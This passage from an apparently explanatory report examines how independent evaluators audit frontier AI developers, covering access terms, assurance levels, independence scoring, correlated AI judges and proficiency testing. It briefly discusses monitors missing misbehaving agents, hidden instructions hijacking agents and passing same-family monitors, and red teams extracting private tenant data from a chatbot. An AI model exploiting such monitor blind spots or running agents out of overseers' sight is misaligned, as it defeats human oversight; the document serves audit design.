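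The announcements cover access in much more detail than how it ends. Transluce's list of terms includes a route for disputes but nothing about termination. Its pilot ends automatically after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and any extension will need OpenAI's agreement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the next one. Amodei promised "ongoing" access at Anthropic, which removes some of that pressure. But Anthropic owns the building, the laptops and the accounts, and Gyges is probably right that it could withdraw access to them.

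Each evaluator can also leave and say why. METR leaving Anthropic would be major news in the industry, which gives METR some bargaining power. It could probably use the threat of leaving only once, and a less famous lab may not have that bargaining power.

### Four levels of assurance

A company that says it "has independent evaluators" could mean any of these arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed distinguishing them with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Higher levels need deeper access and justify more confidence.

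Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch any AI agent that misbehaved inside the company. This example isn't from the paper, but it shows roughly what each level would add:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can speak mainly about one system. It might test a copy of the monitor with planted misbehaviour and accept the developer's word that the monitor runs everywhere.
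- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. It might go through records of internal use and interview engineers to find agents that nobody monitors.
- At AAL-3, it would take still less for granted, and might check whether the records themselves are complete.
- At AAL-4, it could rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as a hidden cluster of computers running unmonitored agents.

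Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI. They describe it as the peak of current practice, so the best evaluators have already shown it is possible, and other developers can reasonably be asked to match it. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, because those companies run powerful models internally before anyone else sees them, and testing a single product can't cover that use. Brundage and colleagues don't yet ask for AAL-3 or AAL-4, because neither is technically or organisationally feasible, but they want research and early pilots to change that.

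By this measure, METR's work at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2, because the evaluators see how the company works as well as what its models do. The OpenAI pilots have some of AAL-2's access but little of its breadth. METR starts with one training run and Transluce with selected tests, so neither could easily judge OpenAI as a whole. These ratings are not official. An auditor claiming a level should state it in the report, along with the questions it couldn't answer.

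Brundage and colleagues also set out rules for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would face a cooling-off period. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for an auditor would have to wait before auditing frontier developers, which keeps people from judging their own past work. An auditor would have to wait before taking a job at a frontier developer, which makes it harder for companies to reward a favorable report with a job.

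OpenAI's November protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses conflicts it can't remove. A cooling-off period for individuals wouldn't address a developer's interest in buying the whole evaluator, so disclosure should also cover takeover talks.

The paper has more than 40 listed authors, including staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would be among the first candidates to do the audits. It does propose controls on auditors, such as an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and a body that could revoke accreditation. Neither exists yet, so the developer still decides which auditors are good enough.

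### What a university could sign

Neither company has named a university among its evaluators. University labs that receive Microsoft's EXTRA gifts can study what they like, but they aren't promised this kind of access. A university that wanted it would have to decide which of the evaluators' terms it could accept.

Publication is the first difficulty. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 for pre-launch tests let assessors use their work in academic papers only after OpenAI had reviewed the text and approved it in writing. They also treated the assessor's own results as confidential. Many research universities refuse to give a sponsor the power to approve papers, but they will usually accept a short delay so that the sponsor can check for its own confidential information. Transluce's terms are closer to this. A university could probably sign Transluce's terms if the contract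 limited the delay, defined what OpenAI could redact and kept the right to describe the redactions. It should refuse the ban on results about internal-only models, or at least make it expire when the model is released.

The 2025 terms also made the contract confidential. Transluce and Apollo have since won the right to explain their conditions in public. A university should insist on at least the same right, because otherwise its name would lend the developer credibility under terms the public could not read.

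Security might be easier than it looks because the developer provides the laptops and the room, but evaluators must also keep what they learn confidential. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR (2026). Such secrecy would be harder in a university department, where people present unfinished work to one another every week and share offices and servers. A university lab could copy METR's rules, though it couldn't tell even its head of department whose model it was studying. Even at METR, attackers stole a key for using public models this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

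OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A university could accept checks on named individuals for stated reasons, but would find a blanket exclusion by nationality much harder to accept. Computer science departments rely on researchers from abroad, and many have rules against such exclusions.

The law may impose such limits anyway. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Universities normally avoid the problem because the rules exempt fundamental research that scientists are free to publish, but the exemption wouldn't cover secrets a developer handed over. Before it picks a team, the university should ask lawyers whether the particular model's code or parameters are controlled.

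Students are the worst fit. A doctoral student needs publishable results and a thesis that examiners can read, but OpenAI's 2025 terms required ordinary confidential information to be kept secret for two years, and trade secrets for as long as they remained trade secrets. A student who spent four months on an internal model might have nothing to publish or put in a thesis. A cooling-off period that does not affect a professor could also keep a graduate from taking their best job offers.

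A university would do better to send permanent research staff, pay them itself and have students work only on released models. The staff could use what they learned inside the companies about where tests fail, as far as the contract allowed, to help design better public tests. The university would need perhaps half a dozen people with no teaching and no pressure to publish every year, and few departments can spare them.

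## Comparing labs on independence and competence

A university deciding whether to send staff into an AI company would want to know what terms other labs get. The table below compares the cases. Some of these organisations may have sound terms in contracts that outsiders haven't seen, so an "unknown" isn't a bad mark.

| Lab or scheme | Host | Who pays | Who selects it | Access | Accreditation for AI work | Control of publication |
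|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYCAIRR, New York | Binghamton University | Donors, state | State | Public and open-weight models, nothing more confirmed | None known | Unsettled |
| AIMSEC | Carnegie Mellon | NIST | NIST | Unknown | None known | Researchers publish, NIST's rights unknown |
| EXTRA labs | 18 universities | Microsoft gives small gifts | Microsoft | Nothing special promised | Unknown | Presumably the labs |
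| UMass Chan's lab | Medical school | State grant, investors, client fees | Clients | Product and training data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Katowice institute | Polish state research network | Unknown | Customers | Physical products | None in its testing scope | Mostly the customer |
| Halos lab | NVIDIA | Unknown | NVIDIA's partners | Design documents | ISO/IEC 17020, Type C | Unknown |
| Firms in AI TAP or CREST | Companies | Clients | Clients | Agreed with each client | AI TAP or CREST | Unknown |
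| Centre for AI Measurement | NPL | UK government | UK government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU notified bodies | Varies | Developers | Developers | Documents, sometimes the model | Designation by a member state | Unknown |
| California's IVOs | Varies | Developers | Developers | Unknown | State designation, not yet open | Individual results may stay private |
| METR at Anthropic | Non-profit | Donors | Anthropic | Employee-like | None known | METR, subject to redactions |
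| Accenture at Anthropic | Consultancy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's | Unknown | Weaker rights than METR's |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-profit | OpenAI supplies computing and workspace, other funding unknown | OpenAI | A few models for six weeks | None known | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models |

CHAI's network of medical labs has no row because it never opened.

A lab that does well in one column may not do well in the others. NVIDIA's lab is the only one here known to have accreditation for AI work from an ordinary accreditation body, but it also has the clearest commercial interest in what it inspects. METR has the most access and takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it. No developer chose NYCAIRR, but so far it is assured of access only to what the public can see. The schemes likely to produce the most audits (AI TAP, CREST, the notified bodies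 and California's IVOs) all let the company under test choose and pay its tester. The publication column has the most unknowns, so a buyer should ask about a lab's publication practices before treating a good report as typical of its findings.

### Audits without an auditor

Published research on AI audits is often vaguer about who conducts them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviews audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. It begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and resulted largely from failures in how the aircraft's parts worked together. In the housing chatbot, the parts would include the language model, the software that searches the regulations, and the staff who take over when a tenant mentions eviction.

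Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents. They kept 58 and compared these with audits in aerospace, which require an independent outside auditor, a procedure that follows a standard or certification framework, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. The 58 all met the last requirement because the reviewers had selected for it, but most didn't meet the other two.

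Only 26 of the 58 documents (44.8%) used the word "auditor", and some of those allowed the auditor to be an employee of the organisation under audit, so the number that named an independent auditor is at most 26 and probably well below that. Davis and colleagues concluded that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly two thirds were concepts or proposals for an audit rather than applications of an existing method. That share is 65.5% (38 documents) in the paper's results but "over 66%" in its discussion.

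These figures describe what researchers have designed, which may differ considerably from what auditors do. The review relied heavily on academic databases and left out ISO standards, and its search ended before most of the labs in the table had started work. It also found that some papers presented work as an audit of a system when only the model inside had been measured. This matters to buyers because a lab's report on a chatbot could make the same claim, and a city would have to read the methods section to find out.

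### Grading independence in three parts

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, from September 2026, gives each audit three separate scores for independence, each from 0 to 3. They argue that the aerospace approach, which treats an auditor as either independent or not, is too crude for AI agents. The principal score covers who controls and pays the auditor. The substrate score covers the AI that the auditor relies on, including the model, its training for good behaviour, its tools, its safety filters and the servers it runs on. The evidence score depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

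| Score | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, filters, tools and servers as the auditee | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, filters or servers | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
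| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records made in protected hardware that proves which code ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because a single weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved pass. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor with the auditee's blind spots will miss what the auditee missed, and false records can mislead an honest expert. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get a grade of 0 if it used the auditee's model and relied on the auditee's account of events. The substrate score can't go above 1 if either side won't disclose which AI it uses.

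METR's work at Anthropic would probably get a principal score of 2. Its donor funding is better than the rubric's description of a 2, but a 3 would require a third party to appoint it and guarantee its access. If METR's staff checked the decisive transcripts by hand, those checks would get a substrate score of 3. If they relied on Claude, the score would be 0 or 1, and an outsider who doesn't know which they did should assume no more than 1. The evidence score is probably 1, because Anthropic creates and stores the logs.

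That makes the overall grade 1 at best, and adding a seventh METR evaluator wouldn't raise it. Anthropic could raise the evidence score by signing its logs as it creates them and filing a digital fingerprint of each batch with an outside organization.

NVIDIA's inspection of the humanoid robot Digit would score lower. The principal score could be 2 for the parts that Agility designed, but only 1 for the computer and software that NVIDIA supplies. The substrate score might be high if the inspectors read the documents themselves, but it would not account for the manual they share with the robot's designers. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that no software inventory lists an error in a shared specification. The evidence score is 0 because the evidence consists of documents from the companies whose designs are under inspection, and this makes the overall score 0 as well.

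The zero means only that a false document could get through. It seems harsh for the work of qualified engineers, and the protocol is meant for AI agents that leave logs.

Even authentic records can be incomplete. A company that applied the protocol to its own register of web pages had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because it might have captured only part of each page. In 74 of these, its software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would read. Signatures on those records would prove that nobody had changed them, but not that they covered the whole page. The protocol therefore has auditors state separately whether each observation finished, what population it came from and what they left out. METR did something similar for redactions by listing the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

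The overall grade also discards useful information. In a numerical model of the protocol, an internal team with a different AI and well-protected records (scores of 1, 3 and 3) did better in the worst case than an outside firm with three 2s, yet the internal team gets the lower grade. Publishing all three scores, as the protocol requires, would avoid this problem.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the chatbot

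A lab with no ties to a developer can still share the blind spots of the developer's system. Suppose the lab must grade 2,000 answers from the housing chatbot and uses an AI model as the judge because housing lawyers would cost too much. The judge belongs to the same model family as the chatbot. Last year the city shortened the deadline for appeals from 60 days to 30, but most of the text both models learned from gives the old deadline. The chatbot tells tenants they have 60 days, and the judge marks the answer correct. Although everyone at the lab has been honest, the lab has approved an answer that will cause tenants to miss their appeals.

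A hidden instruction that takes over an AI agent also tends to get past a monitor from the same model family, and AI judges tend to score text higher when it resembles what they would have written.

Ghanem and Al-Bander quantify this with a model in which the chatbot and the judge each miss 10% of faults. If 90% of a judge's misses come from causes it shares with the chatbot, it catches only 9.9% of the faults the chatbot missed. A judge from another vendor, with 46% of its misses shared, catches 50.9%. They also compare an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family with an internal team that uses different AI and better records. In the worst case, the outside firm finds and reports 8.9% of the missed faults and the internal team 51.6%, even though the model assumes the internal team is less willing to report what it finds.

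Nobody has measured these rates in real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% themselves and took the 46% from a study of AI judges grading text. Their model also leaves out faults that human auditors find on their own. The direction of the effect is believable, but a buyer shouldn't quote the percentages as detection rates.

The study behind the 46% still gives labs reason to doubt that adding more judges will solve the problem. Its nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to about two independent ones. In general, *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is 9 / 4.5, or about 2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

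The best remedy is a check that doesn't depend on an AI model's knowledge. The lab could have a simple program compare every deadline with the current regulations, and ask housing lawyers to regrade a sample. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to check AI judges against human judgement on a representative sample. The sample has to include answers the AI judge passed, because the shared mistakes will be among them.

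### Testing the testers

Labs need proficiency tests because an independent lab may still be bad at its job. Suppose two labs in such a test each make 200 attempts to get a frozen copy of the housing chatbot to reveal a tenant's file. Lab A succeeds 24 times (12%) and Lab B 38 times (19%), so Lab B looks much better at finding the weakness.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the organisers calculate the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if both labs repeated the exercise many times:

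√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 200) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

The gap divided by its standard error, z, is 7 / 3.6, or about 1.9, just below the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. If the labs were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 19 comparisons.

| | 200 attempts each | 800 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's successes | 24 (12%) | 96 (12%) |
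| Lab B's successes | 38 (19%) | 152 (19%) |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| z | 1.9 | 3.9 |

With four times as many attempts and the same rates, the standard error halves and z doubles to about 3.9. Equally good labs would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

NAAIMES recommends using power analysis to work out beforehand how many test items an evaluation needs. Each lab would need about 415 attempts to give the organisers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 12% and 19%. With 200 attempts each, the organisers would miss that difference about half the time and might wrongly conclude that the labs were interchangeable.

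A large z doesn't show which lab is right. Lab B may have better attackers, or it may count an answer as a success when the chatbot reveals only a tenant's first name. The organisers could find out by having each lab grade the other's transcripts. If the gap disappears, the labs differed only in how they counted successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft staff on comparing attack success rates, is relevant here.

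### Why red teams are harder to compare

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of a human red team. Someone who discovers that the chatbot trusts anyone claiming to be a landlord will try ten versions of the same trick, and most of them will probably work or fail together. Suppose each lab's 800 attempts are ten variations on each of 80 ideas, and the results within an idea have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula used for AI judges, every ten attempts count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7 independent ones, so 800 attempts count as only about 216. The value of z falls from 3.9 to about 2.0, which barely passes the threshold.

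A team can also raise its success rate by repeating an attack that works, without finding anything new. Counting distinct weaknesses would be fairer, though the labs would first have to agree on when two attacks count as the same.

Testers also improve during a test, so their last attempt isn't equivalent to their first. A red team's score depends partly on its members, so the score may not hold once they leave.

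The chatbot may change too. If Lab A finds a weakness on Monday and the developer fixes it on Wednesday, Lab B will look incompetent for missing it on Friday. Freezing the model helps, but NAAIMES warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one has compressed it to save money. The organisers should therefore have every lab use the same copy on the same servers.

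Even fixed tests can be hard to reproduce. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how maintainers of a shared collection rerun part of each test and expect to match the reference result within 5%. Their results fall outside that range fairly often because the original researchers didn't publish their exact settings.

### What government institutes found when they tested together

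The closest thing to proficiency testing between AI labs has been three joint exercises published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025.

In the late 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. Chance couldn't explain a gap of more than six points, since the British and American margins were 0.6 points or less. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the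 differences to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

This case is good evidence for proficiency testing. A capable government institute had underestimated a model's score by six points on a simple, well-known test, and a comparison with two other labs revealed the error. An accreditation body that reviewed only the institute's written procedures might well have missed it.

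On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 when tested by the United States, 77.5 by Singapore and 73.3 by Britain. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. If a buyer had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only the American test. Labs can avoid this by agreeing on the instructions beforehand or, as the Singapore AISI account suggests, by reporting the range of scores that different instructions produce.

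The second exercise, in February 2025, covered testing in different languages and compared AI judges with human ones, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. This exercise was the largest of the three but is less useful for comparing labs. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests itself, while the others translated tasks and graded the agents' behaviour. In the cybersecurity tests, the British, Australian and EU teams each varied different settings, so differences in their results could come from the settings or the labs.

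*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. The human graders also disagreed with each other about what was harmful, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and some were readier than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. Two labs could therefore run the same agent on the same tasks and publish different safety scores because they hired different graders.

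Repeating a test also mattered. One agent attempted each of 79 hacking exercises ten times, and on 45 of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A lab that tried each exercise once would get a score that depended heavily on luck. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which is useful for a lab on a tight budget. Some failures weren't the agent's fault. The instructions for one exercise gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and four of the agent's ten attempts failed as a result.

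The report contains an inconsistency that another check could have caught. According to the detailed results, higher randomness settings hurt Model E but not Model F, while the summary of findings states the opposite. A lab that used the summary to choose its settings would worry about the wrong model.

The network's July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators includes many of these lessons. It recommends reporting uncertainty, keeping full logs, and recording the model version and the provider that ran it. It doesn't cover red teaming or the problems specific to testing agents, but the members intend to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

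*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found no later exercise. A fourth could be a real proficiency test if every institute ran the same frozen agent separately and submitted its score before seeing the others'. University and commercial labs could then take the same test.
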